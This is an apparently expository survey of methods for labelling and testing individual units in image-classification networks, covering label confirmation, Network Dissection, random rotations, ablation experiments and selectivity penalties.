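1. They ran 1,370 photographs through the network and noted the unit's highest output, which was 10.90.
2. They put every photograph that produced at least 80% of this output (8.72) in a positive set, and every photograph that produced at most 20% (2.18) in a negative set.
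3. A logic program searched for the category, or pair of categories, that best fitted the positive set and excluded the negative set. It chose "crosswalk".
4. They downloaded pictures of crosswalks from Google Images and ran 186 of them through the network. The unit responded to 165, or 88.7%.
5. They accepted the label because the share was at least 80%.

The search in the third step ranks labels by coverage, the share of photographs in the two sets that a label sorts correctly. Coverage was above 0.96 for every unit that responded to anything, but this is weak evidence that the labels fit, because the negative sets were much larger than the positive ones. With 10 positive and 990 negative photographs, a label that fits no photograph would have a coverage of 0.99. Among two million categories, some will also fit a handful of positive photographs by chance. One unit's label, "paper towels,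 jar", had a coverage of 0.999, but the unit responded to none of the 87 new pictures of paper towels and jars.

Most of the excluded units had labels that failed the test on new images. Of the 64 units, 50 responded to at least one photograph, but only 20 of those had a label that passed.

In a follow-up, *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) applied the same test to labels from two other methods. CLIP-Dissect compares each unit with 20,000 common English words using CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. For the other method, they gave GPT-4, a language model, lists of the objects in the positive and negative photographs, but not the photographs themselves, and asked it to name what set the positive photographs apart.

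| Method | Units with a confirmed label | Different labels among them | Units that also passed a statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic program with Wikipedia categories | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 14 | 25 |

The number of named units in one layer therefore ranges from 8 to 27, depending on the source of the names. GPT-4 yielded the most confirmed labels, partly because its labels were broad, such as "kitchen", "bathroom" and "street scene". Several of these are among the ten scenes that the network had learned to recognise, and units just below the output can be expected to follow the output classes. The researchers preferred the Wikipedia labels because they were more varied.

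### What a confirmed label leaves open

A unit's label is easy to confirm, because the test evidently counted any response at all as activation. Dalal and colleagues describe a unit as activated when its output is at least 80% of its maximum, but their averages show that they did not apply this threshold in the final check. There, 43 of 47 new crosswalk pictures activated unit 1. If each of the 43 had reached the 80% threshold of 8.72, the average over all 47 would have been at least 7.98, but it was 4.17. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, by some of the same researchers, lists matching percentages for outputs "above zero".

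It also ignored what the unit does for other pictures. The row for unit 22 in the 2024 paper reads:

| Unit | Label | Pictures of skyscrapers that activate it | Other pictures that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | Skyscraper | 99.4% | 54.9% |

Unit 22, labeled "skyscraper", responded to all but one of 156 skyscrapers, but it also responds to more than half of other pictures. If one picture in ten showed a skyscraper, only about 17% of the pictures that activate the unit would show one. The strength of the response helps distinguish skyscrapers from other pictures, since the median output for new pictures was 4.42 for skyscrapers and 0.33 for the rest. "Skyscraper" is a fair description of what activates the unit strongly, but a weak response is poor evidence that a picture shows one.

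Unit 18 is a worse case. All three methods found a label for it, and all three labels passed.

| Method | Label for unit 18 | Matching pictures that activate it | Other pictures that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic program | Slope | 92.1% | 69.9% |
| CLIP-Dissect | Dining | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-4 | Outdoor scenery | 92.1% | 73.9% |

A unit that responds to 70% of pictures needs only a small preference for a concept to reach the 80% mark, so it can get contradictory names. The statistical test did not prevent this either, because it checks whether matching pictures tend to produce higher outputs than other pictures, and with enough pictures even a slight tendency passes.

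The rule would also fail a test by Oikarinen, Yan and Weng that removes a random half of the images from a good label. A unit that responds to 99% of skyscrapers will respond to about 99% of any random half of them, so the rule would confirm the narrower label as easily as the full one.

*Error-margin Analysis* tries to fix the method by giving each label a false-alarm rate at several thresholds. For unit 22, the share of other pictures that activate it falls from 54.9% when any output above zero counts to 21.9% when only outputs above 20% of the maximum count. The paper does not give the share of skyscrapers that the unit still detects at the higher threshold, so we can't tell how many more it misses.

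The researchers also misinterpret their error margins. A unit labelled "buffet" exceeds 20% of its maximum activation for 12.4% of pictures without a buffet, and they conclude that at most about 12.4% of this unit's detections are wrong. This confuses the false-alarm rate with the share of detections that are false. If one picture in 100 showed a buffet, more than 92% of the detections would be wrong even if the unit detected every buffet.

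A unit's false-alarm rate depends on what the other pictures show. When the researchers replaced the Google pictures with 1,050 photographs from ADE20K, the rate for the buffet unit at this threshold rose from 12.4% to 25.8%, while the rate for a unit labelled "building and dome" fell from 45.1% to 5.9%.

Combining units identified skyscrapers much better than using single units. Units 22, 54 and 63 all have labels that include skyscrapers, but each also responded to between 51% and 71% of other pictures. All three responded together to 95.4% of skyscrapers and only 29.1% of other pictures. Requiring a fourth unit to respond as well cut the false-alarm rate to 13.1%, but also cut the hit rate to 80.6%. If the three units made their mistakes independently, the trio's false-alarm rate would have been about 20%, so their mistakes partly coincide, but each unit still adds information that the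 others lack.

The layer can contain information about a concept even when the unit named after that concept detects it poorly. The unit labelled "fire hydrant" responded to only 5.7% of pictures of fire hydrants, compared with 13.2% of other pictures. But a linear classifier that used all 64 units recognised pictures of fire hydrants with 92.5% accuracy. The classifier may have relied on the streets around the hydrants, though the information it used was spread over several units.

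### Matching maps with labelled regions

Network Dissection, the method of Bau and colleagues, is stricter because a unit has to respond in the part of the image that shows the concept. It works only for convolutional units. Its image set, Broden, covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, object parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. In most of the images, annotators have marked the exact pixels that belong to each concept.

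For each unit, the method finds the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. The positions above it form the unit's highlighted region, M. If L is the region that annotators marked for a concept, the score is the intersection over union, summed over the images:

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

The score is the area that the two regions share divided by the area that at least one of them covers, so a score of 1 means they coincide exactly. A unit counts as a detector if its best score is above 0.04, and it takes the name of the concept with that score.

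A threshold of 0.04 is lenient. If the unit's region and the concept's region have the same total area, they meet the threshold when just under 8% of each overlaps. By chance the overlap would be about 0.5%, so a detector does much better than chance, but most of its highlighted region can still lie on something else. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors in every network but not the networks' ranking.

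The same score underrates units that match large concepts. A unit's region covers only 0.5% of the total area, so even if all of it lies on the concept, the score can't exceed 0.5% divided by the share of the area that the concept fills. If the concept fills more than an eighth of the area, the score can't reach 0.04, however closely the unit follows the concept. The exact limit varies because the method leaves out images without labels of the relevant type. The score therefore works better for concepts such as wheels and dogs than for ones as broad as "artefact".

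The list can also make broad units look narrow. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the method named one unit "cat", but people who had looked at the images that activated it most strongly said it responded to animal faces. A unit in GoogLeNet responded to both horses and dogs. If the list has no entry for the wider group, the unit gets the name of whichever member fits best, and a count of such names will understate how many units respond to broader groups.

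To test the names, people looked at 15 highlighted patches for each unit of an AlexNet trained on scenes and judged whether the name fit. The test included only units that people had already been able to describe, which were 194 of the 256 in the last convolutional layer. In that layer, people accepted 71% of the automatic names, compared with 91% of the names written by other people. The automatic names did worse in the first layer, at 37% compared with 82%, apparently because the list of concepts has too few colours and textures.

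### Single units and random mixtures

All of these methods start from the assumption that a single unit is the right thing to name. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had questioned this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). A unit's output is one number in φ(x), the list of a layer's outputs for image x. A random direction v gives a weighted sum of all the outputs in that list, with the weights drawn at random. They looked for the images that made each kind of number largest, first with a network for handwritten digits and then with AlexNet.

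The images for random directions seemed to have as much in common as the images for units. Among the digits, the images for one random direction shared loops at the lower left, and those for another shared rounded strokes at the top. The researchers concluded that the space of activations as a whole contains the meaning and that individual units have no special status in it.

Bau and colleagues tested whether random directions in a layer match concepts as often as single units do. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes and replaced them with 256 random mixtures of those units, using a rotation that kept all distances between images the same. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the units did. With partial rotations, the number fell gradually as the rotation increased.

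Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on ImageNet and on a larger set of scenes, and the number of detectors dropped in both. To check that the rotation had not destroyed information, they retrained the three fully connected layers on top of the convolutional ones. Accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it, so the network could evidently use the mixtures almost as well as the original units, although people could name far fewer of the mixtures.

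Both results can be true, because the two groups measured different things. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the few images that scored highest along each direction, while Network Dissection compares regions across a whole dataset and counts how many different concepts appear. For example, suppose a layer has two units, one that outputs 10 for dogs and 0 for bells, and another that outputs 0 for dogs and 8 for bells. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2.

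| Direction | Output for dogs | Output for bells | Strongest images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 10 | 0 | Dogs |
| Second unit | 0 | 8 | Bells |
| Sum of the two, divided by √2 | 7.1 | 5.7 | Dogs |
| Difference of the two, divided by √2 | 7.1 | −5.7 | Dogs |

The strongest images in each of the four rows share a clear theme, as Szegedy and colleagues also found. But the two units together cover two concepts, while the two mixtures seem to cover only one, and the sum responds to bells nearly as strongly as to dogs.

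Zhou and colleagues found a mixture that looked like a very consistent detector of heads in the images that activated it most strongly, but it scored lower over the whole dataset than the best single unit. Szegedy and colleagues had acknowledged that their analysis does not explain how a direction behaves on inputs other than those that activate it most strongly. They also made their comparison only by eye and did not specify which layer of AlexNet they used.

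The rotation test is good evidence that units in the last convolutional layer are better candidates for names than random mixtures of those units. Network Dissection can't score units in fc6 and fc7, so the evidence doesn't cover those layers, but Ozeki and Okatani's overlap measure could be used to test them. If a random rotation of fc7 still produced a direction that separates striped animals from others with an overlap of about 0.36, then the "stripes" unit would match the category no better than a direction from a random rotation. If the best overlap after rotation were much larger, the name would fit the unit better than it fits most directions.

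### Describing a unit with a weighted sum

A single name also fails when a unit responds to different things at different strengths. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each unit of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. On average, the 100 photographs that activated a unit most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, the top tenth for 31%, and the top half for 77%. Strong responses matter more per photograph than weak ones, but a name that fits only the images that activate a unit most still leaves out most of what the unit does.

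Their alternative is to predict the unit's output from several concepts at once:

predicted output = w₁ × P(concept 1) + w₂ × P(concept 2) + …

Each P is the probability that a concept is present in the image, taken either from existing labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. A regression over the whole range of outputs finds initial weights, favouring solutions where most are zero. A search then adds concepts one at a time and stops at ten, or earlier if another concept would barely improve the prediction.

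A single name would not cover everything that one unit in the network's last block responds to. The first weights in its weighted sum are 2.78 for snowmobiles, 2.60 for skis and 1.97 for sleds, and it responds most strongly to snow and skiing. At lower outputs, it responds to dog-like animals. This may be because photographs of sled dogs contain both snow and dogs. Testing the unit on photographs of dogs indoors would show whether it responds to dogs without snow. Another unit in the same block responds to different kinds of bird at different strengths, so "bird" describes nearly its whole range.

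To test a description, Oikarinen and Weng use it to predict the unit's outputs for images not used in the fitting, then correlate the predictions with the real outputs. They make these predictions with a different version of SigLIP, because reusing the same one could hide its errors about a concept. In a second test, they replace the unit's real output with the predicted one and measure how well the network performs. On this test, their descriptions scored more than three times as high as those of earlier methods.

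Part of that advantage comes from length, since a sum of ten concepts can fit a unit more closely than one name. A close fit also doesn't guarantee a description that a person can use. A weighted sum of beagles, terriers and hounds would describe a dog unit accurately, but "dog" is shorter and covers the breeds the sum leaves out. For an animal unit, a sum of ten classes would leave out at least 388 of ImageNet's 398 animal classes. The concept list therefore has to include broad groups as well as classes, or the method will describe a clean animal unit as an odd collection of species.

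## What happens when units are removed

Most methods for naming units test only whether a name fits the unit's output, not whether the network uses that output. The next layer multiplies that output by weights. If those weights are close to zero, or if other units cancel the effect, even a perfect stripe detector would have little or no influence on the network's answer.

In *LINE* (2026), researchers used an image generator to erase the volcano from a photograph while keeping the rest of the scene. The output of a unit labelled "volcano" fell almost to zero. This is good evidence for the label, but the network might recognise volcanoes just as well without the unit. To find out, researchers have to change the unit itself.

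### Switching off a unit

In an ablation test, a researcher fixes a unit's output at one value for every image, leaves the rest of the network as it is, and measures how much worse the network performs. The usual value is zero. Setting all of a ReLU unit's incoming weights and its bias to zero has the same effect. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also describes mean ablation, which uses the unit's average output over the training data, and resampling ablation, which uses its output for another input.

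The value that replaces a unit's output can affect the result, because later layers may work poorly when they receive a value the unit seldom produces. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that fixing units at their mean did more harm than fixing them at zero, so they used zero throughout. The mean may do more harm because many units output zero for most images, which makes zero a more typical value for them.

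### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues wanted to know whether units that clearly prefer one class matter more than other units. They measured the preference with the class selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max)

Here μ_max is the unit's highest mean output for any single class, and μ_−max is its mean output for all the other classes. This is essentially the measure that Gale and colleagues call CCMAS, so a unit can score high and still be a poor detector of its class.

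The researchers tested a fully connected network with two hidden layers, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST; an 11-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10; and ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet. They removed one unit at a time and recorded how much the loss, the error measure that training minimises, rose on test images. In the convolutional networks, they removed a unit by switching it off at every position of its map.

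A unit's selectivity hardly predicted how much damage removing it did. In the MNIST network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In ResNet-50, too, removing selective units did no more harm than removing units with no evident preference. Morcos and colleagues concluded that selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them, for instance with activation maximisation, might be misleading. They added that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features.

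That caveat is important for broad categories. As with CCMAS, even a perfect animal unit would score only 0.43 on ImageNet's classes, and a unit that is off for dogs and on for everything else would score just 0.06. So some of the units that seemed to have no preference could match a category people can name.

Morcos and colleagues repeated the analysis with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's output reduces uncertainty about the class, and got similar results. This measure partly accounts for categories broader than a single class, since a unit that responds to all animals and nothing else carries almost one bit of information about the class. But a unit that splits the classes just as cleanly into two groups that nobody can name would carry as much information.

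### Comparing units within one layer

Pooling units from different layers can also hide a relationship. Consider four invented units:

| Unit | Layer | Selectivity | Extra errors when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 0.1 | 5 |
| B | First | 0.2 | 7 |
| C | Second | 0.6 | 1 |
| D | Second | 0.8 | 2 |

Within each layer, removing the more selective unit has the larger effect, but when the two layers are pooled, the two most selective units have the smallest effects. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

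Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found that removing units from small fully connected networks gave opposite results depending on whether the units were ranked across the whole network or within each layer. They ranked the units by mutual information or by a measure of selectivity, then removed more and more of them in that order. When they ranked all the units together, removing the least informative ones did more harm than removing units at random. Most of these units were in the first hidden layer, and later layers depended on them. When they ranked each layer separately, removing the most informative or most selective units generally did the most harm. The pattern was clear in networks with ReLU units but weak in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs during training.

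Simpson's paradox probably doesn't fully explain the 2018 result, because Morcos and colleagues had also calculated correlations layer by layer and found no positive relationship in the later layers of their convolutional networks. The two groups also removed units differently. If several units carry the same information, removing many units together can reveal a role that removing one at a time misses.

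### The same deletion, scored class by class

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test but recorded how accuracy changed for each class. They removed units from the convolutional layers of AlexNet and ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet or on photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

One unit in the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. More than half the units in the layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points when removed.

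A large loss of accuracy in one class barely changes overall accuracy, which averages all 365 classes. A 23-point loss, for example, lowers the average by 0.06 points. Selective units can therefore seem unimportant when judged by overall accuracy. Suppose that removing one unit lowers accuracy by 20 points in each of two classes, and removing another lowers it by one point in each of 100 classes. Overall accuracy falls by 0.11 points in the first case and 0.27 in the second, although only the first removal seriously harms any class.

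The correlations fit this explanation. In the scene-trained AlexNet, as in the work of Morcos and colleagues, high selectivity was not associated with a large loss of overall accuracy when a unit was removed. Removing more selective units tended to cause slightly smaller overall losses, but larger drops in the class that suffered most.

Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions from the same layers, because the worst of 365 changes in class accuracy will look bad even if all of them are random. They rotated a layer's outputs, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated the result back, which erases one random mixture of units. The worst-affected class lost less accuracy this way than when a single unit was removed. Chance would affect both tests equally, so the difference shows that classes depend more on particular units than on random mixtures of them. Removing a unit and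 removing a mixture had almost the same effect on overall accuracy.

The researchers also tested whether a unit's label predicts which class loses the most accuracy when the unit is removed. They scored each unit against the concepts of Network Dissection and trained a simple classifier to predict that class from the scores. They fitted the classifier to three AlexNets trained from different starting weights and tested it on two others. It was right for 38.7% of the units, far better than chance with 365 classes. Labels from Network Dissection therefore contain information about what a unit is for, but the classifier was wrong about most units.

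### Twenty units for one class

Removing a single unit rarely destroys a network's accuracy on a class. Zhou and colleagues therefore removed further units one by one, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Accuracy on that class fell by an average of about 28 percentage points after five removals and more than 40 after ten. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

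In 2020, Bau and colleagues tested the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 scene classifier. For each class, they removed each unit alone and ranked the units by how much accuracy on that class fell. Accuracy here means how well the network told the class from all other scenes, where guessing would score 50%. They ranked the units using training photographs and tested the ranking on others, so units that seemed important only by chance could not inflate the result.

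| Units left in the layer | Accuracy, ski resorts against other scenes | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the top 20 for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only those top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing the top four units reduced ski resort accuracy to 64.0%. Under Network Dissection, these four units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Across classes, removing the top 20 units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

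The network therefore recognizes ski resorts by combining a small group of units, some of which have names that make sense for the scene, rather than by using a single unit or spreading the class evenly over the layer. The groups for different classes must overlap heavily. With 20 places for each of 365 classes, there are 7,300 places to fill from 512 units, so an average unit is in the top 20 for about 14 classes. Removing the top 20 units for ski resorts also lowered overall accuracy by 0.7 points. Failing on every ski resort could lower it by at most 0.27 points, so accuracy on other classes must have fallen too.

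Bau and colleagues also found that units important to many classes matched concepts better than units important to one class or none. A unit that detects snow, for example, can help the network recognize several kinds of scene, so its class selectivity may be modest even though "snow" describes it well. For a unit like this, the class selectivity index is a poor guide to whether people can name it or whether the network uses it.

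### What ablation shows about fc6 and fc7

The experiments by Zhou, Bau and their colleagues covered only convolutional layers. In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) worked with AlexNet and VGG-19, a deeper network. They removed, one at a time, each of the 4,096 units in each of two fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7. They tested each network on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the five in each class that it handled best.

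| Layer | Median rise in loss | Correlation between selectivity and rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet fc6 | 0.053% | −0.43 |
| AlexNet fc7 | 0.064% | −0.09 |
| VGG-19 fc6 | 0.023% | −0.32 |
| VGG-19 fc7 | 0.030% | −0.10 |

A typical unit made almost no difference. In fc6, the more selective units mattered clearly less, and removing some of them even improved performance.

Kanda and colleagues then looked at 597 units in AlexNet's fc6 that were more selective than the median and whose removal had lowered the loss. Removing one of them made the network slightly worse at the unit's preferred class and slightly better at the others. The improvement on the other classes is expected, because the researchers had picked units whose removal helped overall. The harm to the preferred class is more informative and matches what Zhou and colleagues found in convolutional layers, although the effect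 in fc6 is far smaller.

When the researchers removed many units at once, the network performed best if the remaining ones included both selective and less selective units. "Less selective" is relative here, because the median index in fc6 was 0.90. A perfect dog unit, at 0.79, would have counted as non-selective, and so would a perfect animal unit. We would expect less selective units to matter more if the network relied on units for broad categories, but also if it relied on units that respond to many unrelated classes. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to score the fc6 units against WordNet's groups and then measure how much removing them hurts performance on each group.

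The effects in these layers may be so small partly because of dropout, a training method that AlexNet uses in fc6 and fc7. Dropout switches off a random selection of a layer's units, typically half, at each training step. A network that has learned to work without half its units can't depend much on any one of them. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can become robust to this by copying information to several units. If three units carry the same information and dropout switches off half the layer, all three are off only about one time in eight.

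Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of dropout directly by adding it to AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Removing a unit from that layer then lowered accuracy much less, even for the class it affected most, and far fewer units matched a concept under Network Dissection. Units in the layer before became more important to single classes, apparently to compensate. If dropout has the same effects in fc6 and fc7, it would make their units harder to match to concepts than convolutional units, and removing them would do less damage.

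### Why "no harm" need not mean "no role"

Duplicate units make ablation results hard to interpret. Suppose two identical units detect dogs, each adds 2 to the score for "dog", and the best competing class scores 1.5. Removing either unit leaves "dog" ahead by 2 to 1.5, so each unit seems to have no role, but removing both makes "dog" lose.

Real networks contain a lot of redundancy of this kind. Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 informative units from the fourth hidden layer of a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10 before it stopped classifying images, yet 100 of those units were enough for full performance. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020), Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues removed random units from small networks with two fully connected layers of 512 units each. Accuracy changed only marginally until they removed a large share of a layer, and then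 some classes suffered much more than others. Meyes and colleagues concluded that neither a unit's selectivity nor the effect of removing it is enough by itself to establish the unit's importance.

In very wide networks, a random group of units can stand in for a whole layer. *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021) calls such groups "clones". Above a certain size, each group drawn from the last hidden layer contains nearly everything the layer represents, plus some random noise of its own. To test this, the researchers kept a random group, set all the other units to zero, and repeated the procedure 500 times for each group size. Removing one unit from such a layer would therefore be a poor test of what that unit represents.

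If removing a unit harms the network, the network used that unit, but other units may hold the same information. *Frivolous Units* (2019) distinguishes units that can be removed without any other change from redundant units, which can be removed only if someone adjusts the outgoing weights of the others. In the example with two dog units, suppose the competing class scores 3 instead of 1.5. Removing one dog unit now leaves "dog" with 2, so the network misclassifies the image. Doubling the other dog unit's outgoing weight would completely repair the damage.

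### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation also can't tell us whether a network needed to learn selective units in the first place, because it damages a network that has learned to work with the units it has. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training instead. They added a term to the loss:

loss = classification error − α × mean selectivity

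The mean selectivity is the class selectivity index averaged over the units of each convolutional layer, then over the layers. Training minimises the loss, so a negative α pushes selectivity down and a positive α pushes it up.

Lowering selectivity raised ResNet18's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, from 51.57% without the extra term to 53.60% with α = −1, while mean selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. With α = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the term. On CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos reduced ResNet20's selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about two percentage points. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest positive α they tried, and with α = 5 ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

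The penalty might have moved selectivity from single units to mixtures of units, which it did not measure. To check, the researchers searched for the weighted mixtures with the highest selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, so selectivity had not merely shifted to mixtures. The exceptions were the last two convolutional layers, where the best mixtures stayed about as selective as before.

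These results show that a network can classify images well with much less selective units. But a network trained with the penalty has found another way to do the task, so an ordinary network may still use its selective units, which is what Zhou and colleagues tested. Selectivity may also help at only some stages of training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that it is important for learning in the first few passes through the data.

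The penalty discourages units from singling out one class, but it also does not rule out units that match broad categories. In a dataset of 200 classes, a unit that is on for 100 and off for the other 100 has an index of 0.34, close to the natural average of ResNet18. A unit that is on for nearly four fifths of the classes and off for the rest has an index of 0.12.

### Choosing units by their effect

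More recent experiments have moved from single units to groups, and some choose the groups by their units' effect on the output. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, estimated how much each convolutional unit in ResNet-50 raised or lowered the score of the network's top class for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. They call this the unit's contribution. It can differ greatly from the unit's activation, because a strongly active unit may have no effect on the score or lower it.

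Melander and colleagues then looked for groups of units that often contributed together, and found the group most closely associated with each class. For the "black widow" class, removing 2% of a layer's units, chosen from the two most closely associated groups, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across all 1,000 classes, groups based on contributions worked better than groups based on activations, and fewer removals were enough to eliminate accuracy on a class. This difference is direct evidence that a unit's responses are an imperfect guide to how the network uses it. The method was less effective in a vision transformer, though the researchers think this may be because they had adapted it only crudely.

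In a different vision model, what units responded to was an even poorer guide to how the model used them. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) identified 36 units that responded selectively to speckle, a grainy image corruption. Restoring just these units to their normal outputs did not improve the model's reconstruction of the image, so they were not the ones that needed repair, even though the description of them was accurate.

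But selective units can matter a great deal as a group. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) studied a model whose units are arranged on a sheet, with face-selective units clustered together. Suppressing the most selective 10% of these units impaired the model's recognition of faces. When the researchers drove 15% of the face-selective units towards their "face" response, the model detected a face in nearly every picture. In an audio model, *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found that removing 26 units specific to classical music and jazz improved the recognition of country and pop. Removing selective units from fc6 had similarly improved the recognition of other classes slightly.

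Melander and colleagues also removed groups of units associated with broader taxonomic categories, and reported that this worked as it did for single classes. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether a network uses units for groups such as dogs or animals. But they removed many convolutional units at once, so it is still unknown how much removing a single fc6 or fc7 unit that separates animals from artefacts would impair a network.

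## Why a unit can be useful without matching a category

Some fc7 units in the on-off network divide the classes into two definite groups that nobody can name. Removing units with no clear class preference often harms a network at least as much as removing selective ones. The way training adjusts a hidden unit helps explain both findings.

### What training changes in a hidden unit

For each training image, gradient descent calculates whether a slightly higher output from a unit would raise or lower the loss. For units in the last hidden layer, the answer follows from the standard loss for classifiers, which Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2018), in *Fix your classifier*, write out in full. Let w₁ to wₙ be the unit's weights for the n classes, v₁ to vₙ the probabilities that the network currently gives them, and t the true class. As the unit's output rises, the loss changes at the rate

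v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ − wₜ

If this number is negative, a higher output reduces the loss. That happens when the unit's weight for the true class is above the average of its weights for all the classes, where more probable classes count for more. Here is an invented unit in a network with four classes, early in training, when each class still has a probability of 25%:

| True class | Unit's weight for it | Average weight | Change in loss | Better output |
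|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whippet | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 | Higher |
| Canoe | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 | Higher |
| Goldfinch | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Lower |
| Bell | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Lower |

Training pushes this unit to separate whippets and canoes from goldfinches and bells. The formula doesn't depend on what whippets and canoes have in common. The weights start out random, so the first grouping is arbitrary, and training tends to reinforce it. If whippets activate the unit more than other images do, the unit's weight for "whippet" rises.

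### Two groups of nearly equal size

Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2019), in *Experimental study of the neuron-level mechanisms emerging from backpropagation*, recorded the direction of this push throughout training. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 units each to recognise the MNIST digits. They picked units at random and checked, at 2,350 points in training, whether a higher output would raise or lower the loss for each of 30,000 images. For each image, they then averaged the signs of these effects across the checks. An average of −1 means that a higher output would have lowered the loss at every check, and +1 means that it would have raised the loss at every check.

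For most images the average was exactly −1 or +1, so the direction never changed. About half of the images were in each group. All six displayed units showed the pattern. They came from both hidden layers of three versions of the network, one with ReLU units, one with S-shaped sigmoid units and one with no nonlinear step.

As training went on, a unit's weighted sums for the two groups moved apart in the direction of the push, though they still overlapped at the end.

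Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer did not report which digits fell into which group. If each digit falls entirely into one group, the split is one of 126 ways to divide ten digits into two sets of five. People have names for very few of these, such as odd and even, and those names describe numbers rather than the shapes the network receives. Most of the splits would not look like categories to someone reading the lists of digits.

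The two researchers call their evidence preliminary. MNIST is a small, easy dataset, and nobody seems to have repeated the measurement on ImageNet. The direction may be less stable there because, as a network improves, the classes that compete with "whippet" narrow from almost all the others to a few other dogs, which changes the average weight in the formula.

### How a ReLU unit ignores part of the data

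A unit has only one set of weights for all the images, so it may be unable to separate its two groups completely. ReLU lets it handle part of the task. When the weighted sum for an image is negative, a tiny change in the weights leaves the output at zero, so the image doesn't affect how training adjusts the unit's incoming weights.

In the MNIST network, a ReLU unit ended up separating its two groups much more accurately among images with positive sums than among the rest. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer interpret this to mean that each unit specialises in some of the images and other units in the layer handle the rest.

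If this account is right, a ReLU unit can output zero for two reasons. For some images, a high output would increase the loss. For others, a high output would reduce the loss, but the unit stopped learning from them. The images that leave a unit off therefore need not have anything in common, even if the images that activate it do. The images that activate it may also be only part of the group that training pushed it to detect.

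### Units that separate images with the same label

A fragment of this kind can be smaller than a class. CIFAR-100 sorts its 100 classes into 20 broader groups of five. One group is flowers, which consists of orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2021), in *Intraclass clustering*, trained networks on the 20 group labels only, so a rose and a tulip had the same label. They then looked for units that separated one class from the other four in its group, using the score

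(μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₁ + σ₂)

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's weighted sum for the class, and μ₂ and σ₂ are the same figures for the rest of the group.

In one ResNet, the unit with the highest selectivity score gradually separated rockets from everything else in their group, although "rocket" was not a label in training. A unit for rays, whose score was the median for the 100 classes, did the same less clearly. Very few classes had a unit as selective as the rocket unit.

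In this case, the training labels are too coarse to describe what a unit responds to. ImageNet's labels can also be too coarse. A unit that responded only to plates of food would be on for some "restaurant" photographs and off for others, so "restaurant" would seem ambiguous in a table like the one from the on-off network.

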